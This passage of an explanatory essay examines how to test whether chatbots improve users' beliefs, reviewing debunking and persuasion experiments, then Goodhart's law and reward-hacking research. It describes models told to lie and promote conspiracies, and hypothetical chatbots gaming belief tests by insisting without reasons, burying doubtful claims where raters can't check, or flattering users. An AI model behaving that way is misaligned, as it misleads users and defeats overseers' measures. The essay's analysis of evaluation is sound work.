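*Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper, warning readers that a problem was under investigation. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers reported these problems to the journal after learning that others had trouble reproducing some figures. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original paper, and the reduction in belief is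 still about 20%.

Some of the figures may therefore shift a little, but the main finding looks sound. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who wasn't an author, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes another, ADL-supported study that found a lasting reduction in antisemitic beliefs.

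### When ratings favour the misleading chatbot

A chatbot that can argue people out of a false belief may also be able to argue them into one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers told the model to argue either against the theory or for it ("bunking"), and gave it permission to lie. In both cases, average belief moved substantially in the direction the model argued.

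Participants also rated the misleading chatbot as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against the theory, and they reported more trust in AI after using it. The misleading chatbot therefore came out ahead on the ratings but behind on the test of beliefs.

People rated a chatbot that had permission to lie to them as more informative. Perhaps a chatbot that says a theory has some merit tells a more interesting story than one that says it has none. The participants had also started out undecided, so they had little reason to be suspicious of either side.

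Some of the experiments' results were encouraging. Debunking produced more large changes of mind than bunking did, and a later correction reversed the effect of bunking. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Debunking also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while bunking had little effect on them. But a company couldn't have learned about any of these remedies from the ratings.

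### Chatbots compared with web search

Most people who use a chatbot for information use one that has no instructions to persuade them. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested this case. In the main experiment, 1,147 people in the UK rated their agreement with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Half the statements were true, and these came from reports by think tanks of different political leanings.

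Each person then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and responded to the statements again. The other two topics served as an extra control, since any change there couldn't have come from the research. Comparing people partly with themselves makes the experiment more sensitive.

Doing research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones, an effect of 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. The difference between chatbot and search was only 0.02. The UK's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that knowledge rose by almost exactly the same amount with both.

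That describes the estimate fairly but not its uncertainty. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, and the interval around their estimate runs from −0.09 to 0.13. They point out that this interval contains the negligible range, but to show that the two tools are equivalent, the interval would have to fall within that range. The experiment can't rule out that the chatbots were about a third less effective than search, or about 50% more effective.

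A separate experiment with 1,711 people compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions instructed to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction detectably changed what people believed. Agreeable chatbots did make political attitudes more extreme in experiments by Rathje and colleagues, but the results may differ because those experiments concerned opinions. Here people researched factual questions, to which even an agreeable chatbot might give the right answer. Ordinary GPT-4o may also have been agreeable already, as the default chatbot seems to have been in Naveed and Fain's study.

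Luettgau and colleagues asked about satisfaction only in a separate survey of 2,499 people, just after the 2024 general election. Of those who had used chatbots for political information, 89% found them useful and 87% found them accurate. These results are consistent with the experiment, but the survey involved different people and has no matching figures for search engines. It therefore can't show whether satisfaction ratings would have ranked the two tools correctly.

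The chatbot users also finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the searchers. They learned about as much in less time, which is a good reason to prefer a chatbot. A belief test alone would not measure the time saved, and a company that judged the chatbot by minutes of use would count it as a drawback.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found a similar result in two nationally representative survey experiments on US crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantively from people who used Google in either learning or confidence. This similarity is reassuring, but it doesn't establish that either group's confidence was justified.

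Self-reports would be a much easier way to measure learning. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a voting-advice chatbot that helps people compare parties before an election. Its users were highly satisfied and mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better, with a median of 5 on a 7-point scale. But the odds of reporting a larger gain were 2.4 times as high for people who used chatbots every day as for people who rarely or never did, and people with a positive attitude to AI also reported larger gains. Frequent users may have learned more, or they may just like chatbots. Questions about the parties' positions, asked before and after the chat, could have helped tell these explanations apart.

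### Disputed claims and forecasts

These tests are easiest when the answer is widely known, but people often need help most before then. Researchers from Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon tried debunking conspiracy theories in the days after an event, while investigations were still under way. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, they studied 1,514 American adults with conspiratorial beliefs about either the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. One group talked to a chatbot, another read a sheet of 15 facts with citations, and a control group discussed cats and dogs.

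The chatbot lowered confidence in the theories by about seven points more than the control conversation, roughly five to seven times the effect of the fact sheet. The chatbot's effect was around half that in the original experiments, which makes sense because it had less evidence to work with. When little was known, it mostly warned against jumping to conclusions.

Nobody could have scored these beliefs against a final answer at the time. Lower confidence was still probably an improvement, since a person with little evidence shouldn't be nearly certain. But a researcher who concludes this is judging the evidence, which is closer to what Google's raters do than to marking a quiz.

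Some disputed claims can be settled with enough work, such as whether a published finding in social science can be reproduced. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) studied teams that made this assessment. People working with AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people working without it. Comparisons like this need a human-only group, because without one the AI-assisted teams would have looked like a success.

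The Brier score suits forecasts well because a forecaster states a probability and the outcome eventually becomes known. A researcher could ask people for the chance that inflation will exceed 3% next year, let half of them consult a chatbot, and ask everyone again. But one outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If someone gives an 80% chance of rain and it stays dry, she may still have been right to say 80%. The researcher needs many questions on different subjects, since forecasts on ten questions about the same economy may all be wrong for the same reason.

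### What the test costs

The smaller the effect, the more people a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Effect (d) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Debunking chat against unrelated chat, in Costello and colleagues' Study 2 | 0.79 | about 25 |
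| Ordinary chatbot against no help, for accuracy in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks | 0.12 | about 1,100 |
| Two versions of the same chatbot (invented) | 0.05 | about 6,300 |

Product teams usually need to make the last of these comparisons. Asking people for their beliefs beforehand reduces the sample required, because the analysis can adjust for what they already thought. If the answers before and after correlate at 0.7, the test needs only about half as many people. Even so, several thousand people have to answer questions twice, whereas an ordinary A/B test records the clicks of millions at almost no cost.

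Measuring calibration requires many answers from each person, as well as many people. If a perfectly calibrated person rates ten claims at 70%, chance alone will typically leave a gap of about 14 points between 70% and the share that are true. Researchers can pool answers from many people to reduce this noise, but pooling can hide individual miscalibration. If everyone reports 80% confidence, and half of the people are always right while the other half are right 60% of the time, the group looks perfectly calibrated although nobody in it is.

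Questions that take a long time to resolve are a problem for companies that release a new model every few months. A company could ask only about events due within a few weeks, but users also ask about mortgages and careers, where outcomes can take years to become clear. Testing participants on past events they haven't heard about is faster, but the model may have seen the outcomes in training, in which case the test measures the model's memory.

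A belief test also has to leave out contested claims, because researchers can measure only how certain people are about them, as Rathje and colleagues did. This excludes most personal conflicts and much of what people ask chatbots for advice about. A company's chatbot could therefore pass a belief test on geography and medicine even if it tells every user that they are right in their family arguments.

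Finally, some participants will give the answers they think the researchers want. Someone who has just spent eight minutes hearing a chatbot argue against her theory can guess what those are. Asking again weeks later reduces this pressure, as does asking about claims that never came up in the chat. The effects in Costello and colleagues' first study survived both checks, and belief that is still lower after two months is harder to explain by politeness.

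Paying people according to their Brier score encourages honesty because they can expect the best score by stating what they really think. But payment only works for claims with known answers, and it also encourages people to look them up. Costello and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their second study to keep participants from completing it with a language model. A researcher who pays for accuracy in an online survey may need stricter precautions, because the control group could otherwise learn as much from searching online as the other group learns from the chatbot.

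## Whether an epistemic measure survives being optimized

A company that could afford to test users' beliefs regularly might then train its chatbot to raise users' scores. The scores would probably rise, but users might know no more than before. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about British monetary policy in 1975, though Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, thinks the social scientist Donald Campbell noticed the problem first. How much the problem matters depends on how hard a company selects or trains a system to raise the measure, which is called optimization pressure.

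### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which pursuing a proxy can break its connection with the goal. They often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart happens because anyone who selects for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Suppose a company runs a belief test on 16 versions of a chatbot, with 200 people each, and releases the winner. The winner is probably better than average, but it probably also had a lucky group of testers, so its score will tend to fall if the company repeats the test. The earlier calculation about choosing a chatbot by its ratings worked the same way. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest kind of Goodhart to correct for, since a company that knows how noisy its test is can discount the winning score. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*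 doubts that it belongs under Goodhart's law, because it is only the ordinary, expected error of an imperfect measure.

Extremal Goodhart happens when the relationship between a measure and its goal holds for ordinary values but breaks down at extreme ones. Among ordinary answers, those with more citations may be better researched, but an answer with eighty citations is probably padded. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports an example from training models to reason, in which two of the reward models tested gave quickly rising rewards while the trained model's text became very repetitive and its accuracy fell. *Embedded Agency* points out that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate because the breakdown is sharp, so a small trial may show no sign of it.

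Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then makes answers longer without making them more informative. More crudely, a company could raise its share of positive ratings by making the thumbs-down button harder to find.

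In adversarial Goodhart, other people with their own goals exploit the measure, like the website owners who invent doctors' biographies to seem credible to Google. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A product team whose bonuses depend on a belief test might push for questions that its chatbot handles well. A sufficiently capable model could exploit the measure too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged the models in its experiments too weak to do this and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

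### How a chatbot could raise each score without helping

If a belief test always asks whether astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, a chatbot can raise its score by telling every user that astronauts can't, whatever the user asks about. The developer can also raise the score by testing claims that are easy to teach. A user can learn in one sentence that lithium is the lightest metal, but may still not understand how mortgage interest works after an hour of explanation.

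A chatbot could also persuade people of the right answers without giving them reasons. In an invented example, one chatbot explains its answers and another just insists on them. When the chatbot that explains is right, users move 20 points towards the truth on a scale from 0 to 100. When it is wrong, users move only 5 points away from the truth, because its reasons look weak. The chatbot that insists moves users 35 points towards its answer, whether it is right or wrong.

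| | Chatbot that explains | Chatbot that insists |
|---|---|---|
| Test claims, on which both are always right | 20 points closer to the truth | 35 points closer |
| Harder questions, on which both are right 60% of the time | 10 points closer | 7 points closer |

The test favours the chatbot that insists, although users with hard questions would be better off with the other one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes faults in what a system gets rewarded for from loopholes in the environment where it trains. Drilling the test claims is mostly a loophole, which the company can close by changing the questions. Persuasion without reasons exploits a fault in the reward, so new questions won't stop it.

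A chatbot trained to improve its users' calibration could make everyone hedge, since people who say 50% to everything can be perfectly calibrated. Training on the Brier score instead doesn't fully solve this, because making an overconfident user less sure improves her score and is usually quicker than teaching her. The company could also improve its calibration figures by asking users mostly easy questions, on which they are both certain and right.

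Training on raters' scores favours answers that look authoritative in the few minutes a rater spends on each one. Besides imitating the usual signals of quality, a model might learn to put its doubtful claims in technical passages that raters can't check. The judges in Wen and colleagues' experiments were misled even though they were trying to find the correct answer.

Asking people weeks later whether they regret taking a chatbot's advice at least gives them time to act on it. But people who never discover an error won't report regret over it, and people who do discover one may have stopped using the chatbot before the survey. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot misleads 300 of its 1,000 users. A hundred of them find out, and 80 of those stop using it. The company then surveys the 920 remaining users, and 20 say they regret taking the advice. The company finds a regret rate of about 2%,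 although the chatbot misled 30% of its original users. Training the chatbot to lower that rate could work by making errors harder to notice or by driving disappointed users away sooner.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Even a measure that nobody cheats on can draw effort away from whatever it leaves out. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 for employers who reward one of a worker's several tasks. Manheim gives the example of a school scored half on reading and half on arithmetic, so that science, art and physical education count for nothing. Similarly, a chatbot scored only on whether users know that St John's wort weakens the contraceptive pill gets no credit for telling a woman what to do if she has already taken both.

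Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an incomplete measure stays safe no matter how hard it is optimized. They call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never reduce performance on the true goal. In one of their examples, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, it can raise its score by cleaning the attic instead of the bedroom and kitchen, which leaves the house dirtier. If she rewards it for both the attic and the bedroom, it has to clean at least one more of those rooms to raise its score, and the kitchen is the only room it can neglect without losing points, so the house can't end up dirtier.

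This safety depends on the robot either always or never cleaning a given room. If it can skip days, a robot that cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, scores higher than one that cleans the attic on half the days and the kitchen every day, although the first robot leaves the house much dirtier. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose among all possible mixtures of behaviour, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. One ranks every behaviour exactly as the true goal does, and the other gives everything the same score and is useless. A chatbot can vary its answers in countless small ways, so no practical measure of epistemic benefit is likely to be unhackable.

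The result is less bleak for a company choosing from a short list of finished versions. Skalse and colleagues show that for a finite set of options, there is always some imperfect but useful proxy that can't mislead, though the company would still have to find it. They also acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it rules out a proxy whenever a harmful change is possible, even one that training may never produce.

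How likely training is to find one depends partly on the size of the measure's errors. The earlier calculation about ratings assumed that an answer's appeal follows a normal distribution, in which very large values hardly ever occur. Suppose instead that a score equals an answer's true benefit, which varies with a standard deviation of 1, except that one answer in 1,000 triggers a flaw in the scoring. The flaw adds a huge, random bonus unrelated to benefit. The company always picks the answer with the highest score:

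| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one triggers the flaw | Average benefit of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0 |

Choosing the highest-scoring answer from 100 gives a better result than choosing it from 10. With 10,000, the highest-scoring answer is almost certainly one that triggered the flaw in the measure, and it is no better than average.

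*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak Goodhart effect when the errors in a score are normally distributed. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers.

Developers usually try to limit the effect of reward errors by penalizing a model during training for diverging too far from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. A model can then reach an arbitrarily high average score by producing an enormously overrated answer on rare occasions. Because it otherwise behaves much like the original, the penalty is tiny, and users benefit no more than they did from the original.

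If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true benefit, the penalty works, and training harder keeps increasing the benefit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. Yet other researchers have seen benefit rise and then fall during training. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors aren't independent of benefit, so that answers the reward model overrates also tend to be worse. Flattery would fit this explanation, since the more agreeable versions of a chatbot were also the ones that gave up correct answers under pressure.

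### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) is the closest thing to an experiment on rewarding a chatbot for changing beliefs. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue, and rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after. The researchers then had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of .84).

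In one part of the study, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's beliefs. At each turn a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. They also tried training chatbots to imitate 9,000 or so of the most persuasive conversations. The table shows the effects on open models, along with the difference between two releases of GPT-4o:

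| Change | Persuasion, in percentage points | Share of claims rated accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Picking replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Picking replies by predicted belief change made the chatbots more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Accuracy fell much more in the GPT-4o comparison, but outsiders don't know how OpenAI's training changed between the two releases, so we can't conclude that rewarding persuasion caused the drop.

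One model told to make up information made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive, so the false claims themselves probably weren't what persuaded people. The number of claims seems to have mattered more, since each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to argue with facts and evidence, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It may have run out of well-supported facts and used doubtful ones instead.

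Hackenburg and colleagues rewarded movement towards a position they had assigned, whereas a belief test would reward movement towards the truth. That should help, because a chatbot could no longer gain by arguing for something false, but the test still wouldn't check its supporting claims. A chatbot might convince someone that a vaccine is safe by citing ten studies, three of which don't exist, and she would pass the test while believing those three were real. Using the reward model to pick one reply from a dozen made commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive on average, but full training on the same reward would apply more pressure.

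### What the defences stop

A company can prevent drilling by keeping the test claims secret and replacing them often. Someone outside the product team has to write new claims, settle the answers and keep the difficulty steady, or scores may rise only because the questions got easier. Manheim warns that secrecy weakens as people work out what the test covers, and that managers judged on the results may leak it. Secrecy also doesn't stop a chatbot from raising scores by insisting without explaining, since that works on any claim.

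A company can't train its chatbot on the answers to questions about events that haven't happened yet. If training ends in March, for example, the test can ask about inflation in June. The company has to wait for the outcomes, though, which rules out many subjects. A chatbot could still improve an overconfident forecaster's score by moving her forecasts towards the rate at which such events usually happen, without teaching her anything about this particular June.

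Random audits work better against answers that only look authoritative. Specialists could check every claim and source in a random sample of real conversations, and later ask the users what they believe. A pharmacologist who spends an afternoon checking a polished answer is unlikely to miss a wrong dose that might fool a rater with five minutes. But specialists' time is expensive, and users would have to agree to have their conversations read. Audits could also miss rare harms. Anthropic found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of the Claude conversations it examined, so an auditor would have to read about 3,900 random conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

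Combining measures helps only if they have different faults. Manheim notes that testing students on more subjects does nothing about cheating, and adding a survey of felt understanding to thumbs ratings would have much the same problem, because fluent prose raises both. A belief test plus a fact-check of the chatbot's claims would be harder to game, since the made-up vaccine studies would pass the first and fail the second. But a version that does better on one and worse on the other is hard to judge, because the company has to decide how much each measure counts. Neither measure would detect a chatbot that takes the user's side in every family argument.

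Limiting optimization pressure means training for less time, choosing from fewer versions, or aiming for a set score instead of the highest possible one. In the example with the scoring flaw, a company that stopped at 100 answers would have gained more than one that stopped at 10 and avoided most of the damage. But it would have missed the larger gains from a measure without the flaw. It is also hard to know when to stop, because the score keeps rising after the benefit starts to fall. To see when that happens, a company needs a separate measure that it doesn't train on.

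That separate measure can serve as a guardrail, which can block a release but which the company doesn't try to maximize. A rule against shipping any version that makes users' beliefs less accurate would stop a company from trading accuracy for popularity outright. The rule would sometimes block a good version by chance, and it works only if the company obeys it when a rival is about to launch.

A guardrail can become a target by accident too. If a harmful version has a 10% chance of passing a noisy test and a team tests 20 such versions, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. Companies may also drift towards the minimum a rule requires. Manheim cites Steven Shorrock's observation that after regulators limited the hours airline crews could work, airlines scheduled crews as close to the limit as possible. A rule that accuracy may not fall by more than one point per release allows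 a ten-point fall over ten releases. Comparing every release with the same baseline would prevent that drift, and limiting the number of attempts would make lucky passes rarer.

### Training for well-being

Some researchers want companies to replace the training target instead of adding safeguards to it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every provider should offer at least one mode trained for users' long-term well-being rather than their approval of the next reply. Users would opt in, could leave the mode, and could choose the chatbot's role, such as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them.

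Their example is someone who repeatedly asks whether a romantic interest's ambiguous signals mean anything. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer and may be true, but after several weeks of it she may still be avoiding the obvious conclusion. A rating of each reply would never reveal this. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal that could, in order of cost:

- The cheapest scores single replies for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty.
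- A model could learn to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out from its first part.
- The most expensive compares whole conversations and prefers those that leave people with less regret or greater clarity, which requires asking them days or weeks later.

The signals that are easier to obtain are proxies for the one that is harder to obtain. A model that predicts outcomes is a reward model, so training can exploit its errors as it can any other reward model's. The regret signal is weak because, as already described, misled people may never find out that they were misled. Anderson and colleagues want to validate follow-up surveys before anyone trains on them, and they propose separate limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation.

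Anderson and colleagues answer the objection that people want agreeable chatbots by saying that the ordinary mode would remain available. They accept that follow-ups threaten privacy and that measurement is difficult, but point out that companies already optimize for engagement, which affects people's lives in ways nobody audits. Some critics will find it paternalistic for a chatbot to decide what is good for its users. Letting users overrule it answers much of this objection, though Anderson and colleagues admit that labels and default settings would still steer people.

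Well-being is also a broader goal than epistemic benefit, and the two can conflict. The outcomes Anderson and colleagues care about include more accurate beliefs, less regret and better relationships. But someone might be happier wrongly believing that her novel failed because of bad luck, and training a chatbot only on her happiness would not reward it for correcting her.

### Whether any measure holds as a target

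*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) states the pessimistic view in its title. Training optimizes some measure, so a more capable system will find more of the gaps between that measure and the goal. The case is strongest for measures that depend on users' own judgment. Ratings, return visits and regret all miss the errors that users miss, so hard training on any of them should favour errors that are difficult to notice. Skalse and colleagues' proof also supports the pessimistic view, because it rules out any guarantee that an incomplete measure will keep tracking the goal when a system as flexible as a chatbot is optimized for it.

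Other researchers are more hopeful about limited optimization. In the reward-model experiments, optimizing an imperfect proxy raised the true score for a while before lowering it. Skalse and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care. They recommend using a learned reward to train a system under controlled conditions, then checking the result before release. A belief test also has an advantage over a thumbs-up because the user doesn't decide which answers are correct. A chatbot can still exploit the test, but it can't raise the score by leaving the user with a false belief about a tested claim.

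No measure is safe under unlimited optimization pressure, but companies don't have to apply that much. Mildly selecting chatbots by how their users score on a belief test could plausibly do more good than harm if the questions are hidden and a separate team checks the claims. Selecting just as mildly on thumbs ratings is riskier because, even before any optimization, the ratings miss errors that users don't notice. This is partly a guess, since none of the belief-change experiments described here trained a chatbot on the accuracy of its users' beliefs and then checked those beliefs with an independent test.
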